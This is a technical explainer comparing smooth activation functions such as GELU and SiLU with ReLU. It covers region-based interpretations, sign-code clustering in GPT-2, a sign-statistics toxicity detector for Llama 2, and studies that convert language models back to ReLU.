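Adding the noise to the input of a ReLU neuron gives a different function. The neuron now outputs max(0, z + ε), which is positive when ε > −z. This happens with probability Φ(z) and contributes zΦ(z) to the average. The noise itself contributes φ(z), because the draws that switch the neuron on are larger than average. The result is

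average of ReLU(z + ε) = zΦ(z) + φ(z).

At z = 0 this function, zΦ(z) + φ(z), is 0.399 while GELU is 0, and at z = −1 it is 0.083 while GELU is −0.159. Its derivative is Φ(z) + zφ(z) − zφ(z) = Φ(z), which is positive and increasing everywhere, so the function is increasing and convex. GELU decreases for z below about −0.75 and is not convex.

SiLU, like GELU, is the average output of a unit that passes its input z when z exceeds a random threshold and outputs zero otherwise. For SiLU, the threshold follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative probability is σ, so the average is zσ(z). Adding logistic noise to ReLU's input instead gives an average output of softplus, log(1 + e^z).

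| Noise distribution | Noise in the decision only | Noise in the value too | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | SiLU: zσ(z) | Softplus: log(1 + e^z) | H(σ(z)) |
| Normal | GELU: zΦ(z) | zΦ(z) + φ(z) | φ(z) |

*Fermi-Dirac machines as quantizations of neurons* (2026) designs quantum versions of neurons using the noisy-input form of softplus. Its algorithm applies ReLU to a single random measurement in each run, and the average output over many runs is softplus. The paper has to treat SiLU separately.

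The last column of the table connects these functions to the optimization problem. The largest value that tz + H(t) can reach is softplus, and subtracting the entropy from it gives SiLU. At z = 2, softplus is 2.127, of which 1.762 is SiLU and 0.365 is entropy. Balestriero and Baraniuk suggest that replacing entropy with other penalties would produce new activation functions. The penalty φ(Φ⁻¹(t)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, yields GELU. The best weight is then t = Φ(z), and the largest value is zΦ(z) + φ(z), whose first term is GELU.

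### Every input belongs partly to every cell

At any finite z, σ(z) lies strictly between 0 and 1, so no input belongs wholly to one side of a neuron's boundary. Multiplying the memberships of the two neurons at (3, 1) gives a weight for each of the four cells:

| Sign code | Weight at (3, 1) | The cell's ReLU formula at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.776 | (2, 2) |
| 10 | 0.105 | (2, 0) |
| 01 | 0.105 | (0, 2) |
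| 00 | 0.014 | (0, 0) |

The weighted average of the last column is (1.762, 1.762), which equals the SiLU layer's output. Describing SiLU as a soft choice between regions is therefore exact for a single layer.

But in a wide layer, the weight spreads over so many cells that none of them describes the input well. Suppose a layer has 1,536 neurons, like the small MLP in the first section, and every pre-activation is 4 or −4. The cell with the matching sign code still has the largest weight, but that weight is less than a trillionth. If the pre-activations are 2 or −2, it is about 10⁻⁸⁵. Pre-activations in trained models may well be even closer to zero. Rossi found that most pre-activations in small language models were within 1.25 of zero, where SiLU's membership would lie between 0.22 and 0.78, although those models used a different activation function.

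A soft code also cannot group inputs that share an affine map, which is one of the main uses of a sign code. Because σ is invertible, two inputs have the same list of memberships only if they have the same pre-activations, so the soft code is as detailed as the pre-activations it was meant to summarize. Recovering the groups requires rounding the memberships to 0 or 1, which brings back the sign code and discards the information that made the description exact.

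The averaging also does not carry over from one layer to the next. Suppose the third neuron of the running example, with pre-activation h₁ + h₂ − 1, also uses SiLU. At (3, 1) its pre-activation is 2.523 and its output is 2.336. If we instead calculate its output separately for each first-layer cell and average the four results with the weights above, we get 2.367. The network passes on only the averaged vector, not the separate vector for each cell. A deep SiLU network is therefore not a weighted average of the affine maps of the corresponding ReLU network.

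### The averaged slope is not the derivative

A ReLU neuron's slope with respect to z is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Averaging these with SiLU's weights gives σ(z), but the true derivative of SiLU is

σ(z) + zσ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

The extra term appears because the weights change as the input moves. At (3, 1), the averaged slope is 0.881 and the derivative is 1.091. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises each output by 0.1093. The derivative gives an estimate of 0.1091, and the averaged slope gives 0.0881, which is about a fifth too low.

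The gap between the two slopes reaches 0.224 at |z| ≈ 1.54. For sufficiently negative z, the slopes have opposite signs. At z = −2, the averaged slope is 0.119 and the derivative is −0.091, so a small increase in z lowers the output. Averaged slopes are therefore poor predictors of how the output responds to small changes in the input, which many interpretability experiments rely on.

In a neuron without a bias, SiLU's output is exactly its averaged slope, σ(z), multiplied by z. The derivative multiplied by z exceeds the output by z²σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which can be as large as 0.44. Softplus has σ(z) as its exact derivative, but its output is not zσ(z). In ReLU, the averaged slope equals the derivative and also gives the output when multiplied by z, because the weights are constant inside each region.

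Researchers can choose the slope that suits their question. Holding σ(z) at its value for one input gives part of the frozen linear map, which a later section covers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) makes a related choice in the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the signal by SiLU's derivative at each neuron, but the paper's method multiplies it by σ(z/τ), where τ sets how soft the gate is. This deliberately leaves out the term for how the gate changes with z. The method also softens ReLU's gate, using Φ(z/τ), so that neurons just below their threshold contribute too.

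### Why treating neurons jointly needs orthogonal weights

Multiplying memberships to get a cell's weight assumes that the neurons' states are independent once the input is known. Balestriero and Baraniuk examine this with a joint model in which each input is the sum of the weight vectors of all the neurons that are on, plus noise. With m neurons there are 2^m possible combinations, and the probability of each is proportional to the exponential of

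(sum of z over the neurons that are on) − (sum of the dot products between their weight vectors, one for each pair).

If all the weight vectors are orthogonal, every dot product between two of them is zero and the probability factors into one term per neuron. Each membership is then σ(z), as before, and calculating every neuron's membership takes time proportional to m.

The running example meets this condition, since (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0. If the two weight vectors had a dot product of 1 and both pre-activations were still 2, the weight of cell 11 would fall from 0.776 to 0.560, and each neuron's probability of being on would fall from 0.881 to 0.766. The joint model would no longer produce SiLU, because that probability would depend on the other neuron.

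Transformer MLPs cannot meet the condition. The small model's MLP has 1,536 neurons, but at most 384 vectors can be mutually orthogonal in 384 dimensions. Its SiLU or GELU outputs are still well defined, but the products of memberships are not joint probabilities under this probability model.

Balestriero and Baraniuk found that orthogonality helps accuracy. Penalizing non-orthogonal weights in a convolutional image classifier raised its accuracy at one learning rate from 80.3% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The gains on two other datasets were smaller. With exactly orthogonal weights and Swish, the network reached 61.2% on the 100-class version, compared with at most 46.3% with the penalty alone. That run changed both the weights and the activation function, so it does not isolate the effect of orthogonality. Better accuracy also does not show that the joint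 model describes the data.

### Later uses of the β family

The Swish family continuously connects smooth networks to networks with exact linear regions. *Stochastic activations* (2025) describes training language models with SiLU and then switching directly to ReLU for the last 5% to 20% of steps, with a spike in the loss at the switch.

*λ-GELU* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) uses xΦ(λx), the Gaussian counterpart of Swish, to approach ReLU gradually. Each layer learns its own λ, which is at least 1, during training. A separate procedure raises λ steadily after the first quarter of training, so that ReLU can replace the activation at the end. Learning λ is difficult because the output's sensitivity to it, x²φ(λx), shrinks towards zero for most inputs as the gate sharpens, so the researchers gave λ a learning rate nine times that of the weights. In a small classifier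 of clothing images, this let λ change substantially while keeping accuracy close to GELU's.

*Curvature Tuning* (Hu, Gamba and Balestriero, 2025) softens networks trained with ReLU by replacing every ReLU with the average of Swish and a rescaled softplus, both controlled by β, without changing the weights. Swish lies below ReLU and softplus above it, so either one alone would shift the outputs of every layer, and the shifts would build up with depth. If the two have the same sharpness η, the area between each curve and ReLU is π²/(6η²), so their average has no net shift over evenly spread pre-activations. In Curvature Tuning, softplus is slightly sharper than Swish, but the difference is small when β is near 1.

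*Curvature Tuning* calls the network linear at β = 0 in an early description of its method. By the paper's formula, only the Swish half is linear at that value, because the other half is ordinary softplus. The error does not affect the experiments that used a single β for the whole network, because they kept β at 0.5 or above.

To test the method, Hu, Gamba and Balestriero took image networks pretrained with ReLU on ImageNet and trained only a new linear classifier on top for each of 12 other datasets. They chose β by its accuracy on held-out data. Average test accuracy rose from 73.96% to 75.34% for the 18-layer network, but only from 76.52% to 76.55% for the 152-layer one. The best β averaged 0.84 and 0.96 respectively, which corresponds to gates about 5 and 24 times as sharp as SiLU's. These networks therefore worked best with activations much closer to ReLU than to SiLU.

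Fitting many separate values of β, along with the mix of Swish and softplus, helped more, raising the average for the 50-layer network from 76.24% to 81.31%. The learned values of β were mostly near 0 and 1, though the researchers note that their constraints on the parameters may have contributed to this.

The paper reports a gain of more than 1,000% in accuracy under adversarial attack, meaning on images altered slightly to fool the classifier, but the starting accuracies were very low. The 50-layer network's accuracy on attacked ImageNet images rose from 0.3% to 9.3%. The researchers also chose the β for each benchmark by its score on that same benchmark.

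The method has been less useful for transformers so far. Attention is not a max-affine spline, so the theory covers only the MLPs. Hu, Gamba and Balestriero replaced GELU with ReLU in two sizes of Swin, an image transformer, and trained both from scratch on a ten-class dataset before applying the method. A single β raised average accuracy on the 12 datasets from 41.64% to 42.16% in the smaller model and from 40.52% to 40.56% in the larger one.

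## Grouping text by neuron signs in GPT-2 and Llama 2

Researchers can compute a sign code for any network whose neurons have pre-activations, even if the code doesn't fix an affine map. They did this for GPT-2, which uses GELU, in 2022, and for Llama 2 and Mistral, which use SwiGLU, in 2024. Both studies found that signs are related to what a text is about, which may or may not support the region picture.

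### Clustering tokens by their codes

Black and colleagues expected anything a network recognizes to correspond to a group of neighbouring polytopes. Two polytopes that share a border have codes differing in one digit, so a ReLU network applies similar affine maps in both unless the neuron for that digit has unusually large weights. The Hamming distance between two inputs' codes, which is the number of digits that differ, should therefore roughly measure how differently the network treats those inputs.

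To try this on a language model, they ran text from the Pile, a large public collection, through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. Lee Sharkey, one of the two lead authors, later explained that they took six evenly spaced tokens from each 1,024-token sequence, skipping the first 100. They reduced each token's pre-activations to signs and grouped the resulting codes by Hamming distance with HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters and leaves out isolated points.

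Many of the clusters made sense. One cluster in early layers contained "http" and "https", and one in later layers contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Some codes covered several layers. Codes from the last three layers, with 9,216 digits, produced a cluster of references to figures and tables, and codes from the last five produced one for spans of time. Black and colleagues judged the clusters by reading samples from them, and some of their labels are uncertain. For example, they describe one cluster as words followed by commas, with "or conjunctive pronouns?" added in brackets.

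They had also clustered the raw activations, with similar results, and were mildly surprised that the signs alone were enough. Their explanation is that each digit restricts where the input can be. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 such restrictions apply to a vector of only 768 numbers, so the code still locates the vector quite precisely.

The same experiment also gave some support to directions. A single direction crosses many polytopes, so if polytopes were the only units that mattered, it might mean different things at different magnitudes. Black and colleagues used nonnegative matrix factorization, which breaks a table of numbers into a few recurring patterns, to find 64 directions in layer 4. They plotted how closely each token's activation vector aligned with each direction and coloured the tokens by sign cluster. The tokens that aligned best with a direction mostly shared a meaning, and Black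 and colleagues concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer. The plots included only the best-aligned tokens, so they do not show what a direction means when it is weakly present.

### The extension to GELU, and an objection

Black and colleagues write that they discuss piecewise linear functions because straight lines are easier to think about. They extend their argument to GELU using the soft memberships of *From Hard to Soft*. Sharkey gave the same answer to readers who asked about smooth activations.

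The theory was supposed to fit smooth networks by using probabilities, but the GPT-2 experiment rounded them to zeros and ones, so it could not test this soft version. Black and colleagues list blurred boundaries and attention among their open questions.

In a discussion of the paper, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted that polytopes were needed. He pointed out that normalization rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on everything in it, so an unrelated change could move a feature tied to one polytope into another. This should push models towards using meaningful directions.

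Sharkey agreed that this seemed reasonable, but said a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through the origin, each polytope extends outwards without limit and is essentially a set of directions. He thought polytopes were relevant only for explaining what perfectly linear models cannot explain.

Nanda answered that interpreting directions had never required the network to be linear. The nonlinear steps turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and researchers have to work out how, as he had done for a network that learned modular addition. He added that every ReLU network, even a randomly initialized one, manipulates polytopes. This fact is therefore no evidence that polytopes are a useful unit of explanation. The 64 directions in GPT-2 fit Nanda's view at least as well as Sharkey's.

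### Counting signs in Llama 2 and Mistral

Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, used signs to build a detector. Llama 2 and Mistral have gated MLPs, and the detector reads the pre-activations of the gate branch only. In each layer it calculates two numbers for each token and summarizes them over the text:

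| Number calculated for each token | Summaries over all tokens |
|---|---|
| Share of gate pre-activations that are positive | Mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation |
| Distance to the nearest neuron's boundary | Minimum, mean, standard deviation |

The distance from an input to a neuron's boundary is |z|/‖w‖, the size of the pre-activation divided by the length of the weight vector. Seven statistics per layer give 224 numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and 560 for Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers.

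These statistics keep very little of the sign code. A token's code in one layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 digits, and the detector keeps only the share of ones, not which neurons they belong to. In the two-neuron layer from the earlier sections, cells 10 and 01 would both score ½, although the layer applies a different map in each. The other three statistics use the sizes of the pre-activations as well as the boundaries. Balestriero and colleagues say the first four capture which polytope a token falls in, but a count isn't enough to determine that.

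The detector nevertheless scored very well on AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The toxic texts included offensive Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw collection and 20,000 samples from the Pile, each with a toxic sentence inserted at a random position. The harmless texts included questions people wrote for a chatbot dataset and the same Pile samples without the inserted sentences.

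| Classifier | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all layers | 99.18% | 98.45% |
| Random forest, first three layers | 94.68% | 93.73% |
| Linear, with clean Jigsaw comments among the harmless texts | 89.80% | 88.14% |

The best of six existing toxicity classifiers reached 82.08% on the same benchmark. That comparison favours the new detector, because Balestriero and colleagues trained it on part of the same collection but used the existing classifiers as released.

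The last row of the table raises a bigger problem. The paper's description of the benchmark lists clean Jigsaw comments among the harmless texts, but its appendix refers to toxicity evaluations that left them out, and reports the lower scores for a version that includes them. Without clean comments, a classifier can do well on the Jigsaw part by recognizing Wikipedia comments, without detecting toxicity. The statistics are well suited to this, since a linear classifier using the Llama 2 statistics picked out the clean Jigsaw comments with an AUC of 99.33% in a separate test with seven sources of text.

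The inserted sentences have a similar weakness, because a toxic sentence in a patent or a piece of code is also out of place, and a minimum or maximum over all tokens can pick up one odd token. Inserting harmless sentences into other samples would have shown whether the method was detecting toxicity or text that didn't belong. The figure of about 90% is therefore the better estimate of how well the method detects toxicity, though even that may include some recognition of sources.

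### Is the piecewise affine formula exact?

Balestriero and colleagues derive their statistics from a formula that writes the MLP as a sum over regions:

MLP(x) = Σ_ω (A_ω x + b_ω) · 1[x ∈ ω]

Here A_ω and b_ω define the affine map of region ω, and the last factor is 1 if x lies in that region and 0 otherwise. The paper acknowledges that Llama 2's activation is smooth, but describes it as a ReLU with probabilistic membership. It concludes that the formula is "an exact formulation of the MLP as used in LLMs", which is incorrect for two reasons.

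The first is that the factors are 0 or 1 rather than probabilities, which preserves the regions but computes ReLU instead of SiLU. Replacing them with probabilities reproduces a layer of SiLU neurons exactly, as the previous section showed, but then every region contributes at every input and the layer is not affine anywhere.

The formula also leaves out the linear branch of the gated block, which multiplies each neuron's activation by another projection of the same input. Llama 2's MLPs have no biases, so even if the gate used ReLU, doubling the input would double both factors and quadruple the output, whereas under the formula the output would only double.

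Balestriero and colleagues also prove that adding normalization and the skip connection around the MLP does not change the sign pattern. This result covers only which cell an input falls in, not what the MLP computes there. The detector can be accurate even if the formula is not exact, so its accuracy is not evidence for the formula.

### Informative codes and exact regions

Signs can be informative about a text without determining the map that the network applies to it. In ReLU networks, the signs can determine the map and still reveal little about the text. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) examines a small transformer whose ReLU MLPs have no biases, so the code fixes each MLP's map. Among 220,738 samples, the first layer had 67,313 distinct codes and the second had 145,834, an average of only 3.3 and 1.5 samples per code. Balestriero and colleagues likewise expect almost every token to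 fall in a region of its own. Such exact regions are too small to serve as categories of text, and Black and colleagues found their categories by grouping similar codes rather than identical ones.

GPT-2 shows the reverse, because signs that group text sensibly do not fix the map. As the two-neuron GELU layer showed, inputs with the same code can have different slopes. We can calculate how much the sign reveals about the slope if pre-activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0:

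| Standard deviation of pre-activations | Share of the slope's variance that the sign explains |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 3 | 93% |
| Any value, with ReLU | 100% |

The sign is a good clue to a GELU neuron's slope, but it leaves much of the variation in slope unexplained when pre-activations are small, as they were in most of the small models that Rossi measured. These figures are for single neurons, and how far the errors cancel across 3,072 neurons depends on the weights.

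A direct test would check whether the MLP's Jacobians are more alike at tokens with similar codes than at tokens that are equally close in the residual stream but have different codes. Neither study ran this test, and their experiments provide evidence only about whether the signs are informative.

### What a control would show

That conclusion still leaves open where the information comes from. If we replace the input weights of one GPT-2 MLP with random vectors and remove the biases, each neuron gives two inputs separated by an angle θ different signs with probability θ/180°. At 60°, about 1,024 of the 3,072 signs differ, give or take 26, so the Hamming distance measures the angle to within a degree or two.

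If tokens with similar meanings already point in similar directions when they reach the MLP, signs computed with random weights should group them too. If those clusters were as good as the ones from the trained weights, the MLP's own boundaries would have contributed nothing. Better clusters from the trained weights would suggest that the boundaries separate meanings. Black and colleagues did not run this control, and their comparison with raw activations cannot replace it because those activations came from the same trained weights.

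The only comparison between a trained network and an untrained one used images. In the trained classifier, activations from images of different classes had slightly more polytope boundaries between them, per unit of distance, than activations from images of the same class. The untrained classifier did not show this difference.

The toxicity detector needs a different control. With random gate weights, nearly half of the 11,008 signs would be positive for almost every token, and the share would typically vary by only half a percentage point, so random projections would remove most of what the four sign statistics measure. If the detector failed with them, that would show only that the share of active neurons in a trained gate varies with the kind of text. A more useful comparison would use equally simple statistics of the raw activations, such as the average pre-activation or the length of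 the residual vector. Balestriero and colleagues report no such baseline.

Later work includes some of the missing comparisons. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) used eight neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small to predict which tokens were in the top quarter for nonlinearity, meaning how far the MLP's output was from its best affine approximation. Balogh counted a neuron as on if its GELU output exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to a pre-activation of about 0.18. On/off values gave 79.2% accuracy and the full activations 78.8%. Balogh concludes that reducing the activations to on and off loses essentially nothing, but always guessing "not in the top quarter" would be right 75% of the time, so there was little accuracy to lose. For predicting the size of the MLP's output, the on/off values explained 22% of the variance and the full activations 36%.

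Balogh's evidence for a pattern among particular neurons is stronger. One neuron in the last layer was on for 94.7% of the tokens where seven other neurons were all off, and for 0.5% of the tokens where all seven were on. In 1,000 random selections of neurons with roughly similar firing rates, the largest such difference was 53.5 percentage points. An untrained GPT-2 did not show the pattern. Removing the whole MLP also raised perplexity by 43.3% for tokens where all seven neurons were off, compared with 10.1% where all seven were on. However, the pattern did not appear in GPT-2 Medium or Large.

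*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) provides the closest thing to a control for the toxicity result. It uses the signs of the residual stream's coordinates. No activation function acts on these coordinates, so their signs do not mark the boundary of any region.

Nalagatla and colleagues trained two toxicity classifiers on the same labelled examples in each of eight models. One counted each coordinate's sign as a vote for or against toxicity, and reached an AUC of 90% to 93% at its best layer. The other, a linear classifier on the raw values, reached 91% to 95%. The benchmark differs from the one used for Llama 2, so these scores can't be compared directly with the Llama 2 results. The signs had no connection to linear regions but were nearly as useful as the full activations, so the accuracy of a sign-based detector is not evidence of linear regions.

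The information does depend on training. Nalagatla and colleagues also looked for 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, in the signs of single tokens. They could detect nearly all of them in four trained language models, but at most 11 when the weights were random. This control differs from randomly projecting a trained model's activations, because randomizing all the weights also destroys whatever organization the residual stream had. In the trained models, the same method worked on the MLP gates, where zero is a threshold, and on attention's key and value projections, where it is not.

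## Replacing GELU and SiLU with ReLU in language models

In an MLP without gating, replacing GELU or SiLU with ReLU would make the sign code determine the affine map again. Engineers have put ReLU back into language models several times, but they did it for speed. A ReLU neuron that is off outputs exactly zero, so a computer can skip the weights that multiply that zero. Activation sparsity is the share of neuron outputs that are exactly zero.

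### Training from scratch and converting trained models

For *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues trained four versions of OPT 1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. The versions used ReLU, GELU, SiLU and zσ(8z), a much sharper member of the Swish family. All four performed about equally well. The researchers concede that GELU or SiLU may sometimes do slightly better, but they expect ReLU to catch up with slightly longer training.

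They also converted two trained models: Falcon 7B, which uses GELU in an ungated MLP, and Llama 7B, which uses SiLU in the gate branch. They replaced these functions with ReLU and fine-tuned (further trained) the models on 30 billion tokens, about 3% as many as in Llama's original training. In a second version, they also inserted a ReLU after the normalization steps and fine-tuned on 50 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests with no worked examples in the prompt. The down projection is the MLP's last matrix, which maps the neuron outputs back to the residual stream.

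| Model | Average accuracy | Zeros entering the down projection | Billions of operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 66.8% | 1% | 6.6 |
| Falcon 7B, ReLU in the MLP | 65.2% | 94% | 4.1 |
| Falcon 7B, ReLU also after normalization | 64.8% | 95% | 2.2 |
| Llama 7B, original | 68.4% | 0% | 6.6 |
| Llama 7B, ReLU in the MLP | 67.1% | 62% | 4.8 |
| Llama 7B, ReLU also after normalization | 66.4% | 65% | 2.9 |

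The change in accuracy varied across benchmarks. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, the first conversion lowered Falcon's accuracy from 74.5% to 69.2%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, neither model's score changed by more than 0.3 points. One of the published scores for the original Llama, 69.9% on HellaSwag, is probably a misprint, because the score would have to be about 56% to produce the printed average.

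The original models in this table did not receive the extra fine-tuning, so part of the gap may come from the fine-tuning rather than from ReLU, as Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, is fairer because they fine-tuned each model with SiLU, GELU and ReLU. All three versions of Llama scored about 35%. Falcon's scores, between 26% and 28%, are too close to the 25% expected from guessing to reveal a difference.

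### How much accuracy the swap costs before fine-tuning

Mirzadeh and colleagues show the initial drop only in a graph, where the model quickly recovers most of the lost accuracy. Two other papers give numbers for similar swaps.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Fine-Tuning Memory Overhead by Approximate and Memory-Sharing Backpropagation*, replaced SiLU in two Llama models with a function made of four straight pieces, without retraining. Accuracy on MMLU fell to no better than guessing, from 35.6% to 23.4% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.3% to 23.5% in the 13-billion-parameter one.

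For most inputs, this substitute approximates SiLU better than ReLU does, but near zero it is worse. By its published formula, it outputs −0.255 at z = 0, where SiLU and ReLU both output 0. Neurons that should contribute almost nothing therefore contribute a sizeable amount. The experiment shows that errors of this size can ruin a trained model, but replacing SiLU with plain ReLU might do less damage.

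In *Stochastic activations*, researchers at Meta trained a gated model with 3 billion parameters that applied SiLU to positive pre-activations and either SiLU or ReLU, at random, to each negative one. Its loss on held-out text, the logarithm of perplexity, was 1.995. Switching entirely to ReLU after training raised the loss to 2.753, more than doubling perplexity, even though the model had trained with ReLU on about half of its negative pre-activations. When the researchers instead used ReLU for the last 5% of training, the loss was 1.994.

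### Recovery from larger changes

Fine-tuning can also recover from a larger change than replacing SiLU with ReLU. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced Llama's SiLU with ReLU(z − 1), which stays at zero until z reaches 1. After fine-tuning, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary ReLU. For large z, ReLU(z − 1) is almost 1 below SiLU, whereas ReLU never differs from SiLU by more than 0.278. The original model may have been close to a ReLU network, but that would not explain recovery from this larger change.

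The original models had no activation function after normalization. Adding a ReLU there set about half of the numbers entering the attention projections to zero, but accuracy after fine-tuning was only 0.4 points lower for Falcon and 0.7 points lower for Llama than with ReLU in the MLP alone. Similar accuracy after retraining shows that a model can do the task without a smooth activation, but not that the original model computed a nearly piecewise linear function.

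Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that the distribution of pre-activations hardly changed during fine-tuning, which may mean that the network's behaviour did not change either. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, saw something similar when they converted three image classifiers from GELU to ReLU with one pass through the training data. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, and the share of negative pre-activations changed by at most seven. They conclude that conversion barely changes the weights. However, two models can have the same distribution of pre-activations while different neurons switch on for a given input. Comparing the MLPs' outputs and Jacobians on the same inputs before and after conversion would better test whether behaviour changed.

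*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) shows that fine-tuning can hide the harm done by replacing an individual MLP with its best-fitting linear map. In one early Llama block, the replacement raised perplexity by 16.2. After fine-tuning, perplexity was 5.6 below that of the original model. However, the same fine-tuning with the original block lowered perplexity by 16.0, so the linear map was still about 10 points worse.

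The same study shows that a close fit to a block's outputs does not guarantee similar behaviour. A linear map explained 96% of the variance in the output of Llama's first MLP, but using it in place of the MLP raised perplexity by 76. For GPT-2's first MLP, a linear map explained only 79% of the variance, yet the same replacement raised perplexity by only 2.6.

### Why so many outputs are zero

If pre-activations were symmetric around zero, a ReLU layer would be about 50% sparse. Trained models are often much sparser. Shvetsov and colleagues trace this to the start of training. They prove that, in a newly initialized ReLU network, the gradient with respect to a positive pre-activation is positive on average. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it makes later weights more negative and pushes pre-activations down. The effect appeared even when they trained on random data.

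They also trained GPT-nano, an ungated 124-million-parameter model, with several activation functions. About 89% of its pre-activations were negative with either ReLU or GELU. Setting the smallest outputs to zero hardly affected the loss until about 91% were zero. Across all their experiments, which included image models, performance typically collapsed once more than about 70% of outputs were zero.

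In an ungated ReLU model, activation sparsity is the share of zeros in the sign code, which marks each neuron as on (1) or off (0). Tokens in the same text tend to activate the same neurons. In OPT 6.7B, about 3% of neurons are on for a typical token. If each token activated a random 3%, about 1% of neurons would remain unused after 150 tokens. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about half remained unused, so the affine maps applied within one text use a limited set of neurons.

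### Smooth and ReLU models trained side by side

In later comparisons, smooth activations usually perform slightly better than ReLU. Shvetsov and colleagues measured a loss of 3.290 with ReLU and 3.260 with GELU in GPT-nano, so ReLU's perplexity was about 3% higher. *Stochastic activations* compares ReLU with SiLU in gated models and reports that ReLU's perplexity was about 4% higher with 1.5 billion parameters and 7% higher with 3 billion. ReLU's average score on 12 benchmarks was also lower, at 0.441 against SiLU's 0.454 for the smaller model and 0.486 against 0.515 for the larger one.

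This does not fit Mirzadeh and colleagues' expectation that activation functions matter little once models and datasets are large. But two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the result may depend on how the models were trained. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) found that gated models with ReLU and models with squared ReLU both performed comparably to SwiGLU models of the same size trained with the same recipe. The squared ReLU models lost less than 0.1% in performance at a sparsity close to 90%.

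Squaring can also improve GELU. In GPT-nano, squared ReLU reached a loss of 3.251 and squared GELU 3.233, both lower than ordinary GELU's. Developers can train models with hundreds of billions of parameters using squared ReLU, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron 3, described in the first section.

### What the small negative outputs do

SiLU differs from ReLU on both sides of zero. *Stochastic activations* provides the most direct test of which side matters. Its experiments included two hybrids, each with SiLU on one side and ReLU on the other. The table gives the loss on held-out text after training from scratch with each function.

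| Below zero | Above zero | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | SiLU | 2.122 | 1.974 |
| SiLU | z | 2.124 | 1.980 |
| 0 | SiLU | 2.151 | 2.033 |
| 0 | z | 2.161 | 2.043 |

An activation that uses SiLU for negative inputs and ReLU for positive inputs keeps more than 90% of SiLU's advantage over ReLU. The reverse combination keeps about a quarter of it in the smaller model and a seventh in the larger one. The first hybrid is linear for positive inputs, and it is not smooth because its slope jumps from ½ to 1 at zero. SiLU's advantage in these models therefore comes mainly from its behaviour below zero, not from a smooth transition.

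*Deriving Activation Functions Using Integration* (2024) reports a similar test in Llama-style models with 1.1 billion parameters. The test used an activation whose slope increases steadily for positive inputs, and varied its output for negative inputs. Perplexity was 18.40 when that output was zero, 18.18 when it matched SiLU's, and 17.84 when the model could learn its shape. Plain SiLU reached 18.57, so changing the positive side also helped in this case.

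Researchers trained each of these models with the activation function they then tested. Zeroing negative values in a finished model instead tests whether that particular model uses them. Kong and colleagues did this for the gate neurons whose pre-activations were furthest from a normal distribution, with the severe effects on perplexity and grammar described earlier. They also measured how many of the most ordinary neurons they had to treat the same way to raise perplexity as much as 1% of the unusual ones did. It took roughly 50% in Mistral 7B, 35% in Llama 3.1 8B and 20% in Qwen3 8B. Most neurons' negative values therefore matter little individually, but zeroing them in many neurons at once raises perplexity.

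The two groups of neurons also affected different abilities. In Llama, zeroing the negative values of the unusual neurons mostly harmed grammar, but also raised the average error on eight other benchmarks by about 4 percentage points. Doing the same to 40% of neurons, chosen from the most ordinary ones, left grammar largely intact but raised the average error on those benchmarks by about 11 points. In a separate series of models, the same zeroing did more harm later in training. This suggests that models learn to use the negative values, and that these values are more than a by-product of smooth optimization.

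SiLU's outputs never fall below about −0.278, but its negative outputs can still matter, partly because gating multiplies them by the linear branch. If the gate's pre-activation is −1.28 and the linear branch gives 10, the product is −2.78, whereas with ReLU it would be zero.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe how SiLU's negative outputs can reverse a neuron's effect. Suppose the gate responds when the next word is likely to be a verb, and the linear branch responds to evidence for the word "review". The neuron strengthens that evidence when the gate is positive and weakens it when the gate is slightly negative, whereas a ReLU neuron would do nothing in the second case. Gerstner and Schütze report finding neurons in trained models for which treating SiLU as ReLU is clearly wrong.

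### Separating the output from the gradient

During training, SiLU gives a neuron a nonzero output for negative inputs and a gradient that can change its weights, while ReLU gives neither. In the ReLU models of *Stochastic activations*, many neurons had gate weights close to zero and were effectively dead. Training with SiLU first eliminated these dead neurons.

Models that trained with the random mix and switched to ReLU at the end reached a loss of 2.138 with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.992 with 3 billion, recovering 59% and 74% of the gap between ReLU and SiLU, respectively. That part of the gap must come from how ReLU models train, since the finished networks also use ReLU.

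Shvetsov and colleagues tested the gradient separately by computing outputs with ReLU and gradients with the slope of a smooth function. GPT-nano's loss was 3.291, no better than with ordinary ReLU, so a smooth gradient alone was not enough to improve that model. However, dead neurons may have been a smaller problem there than in Meta's gated models.

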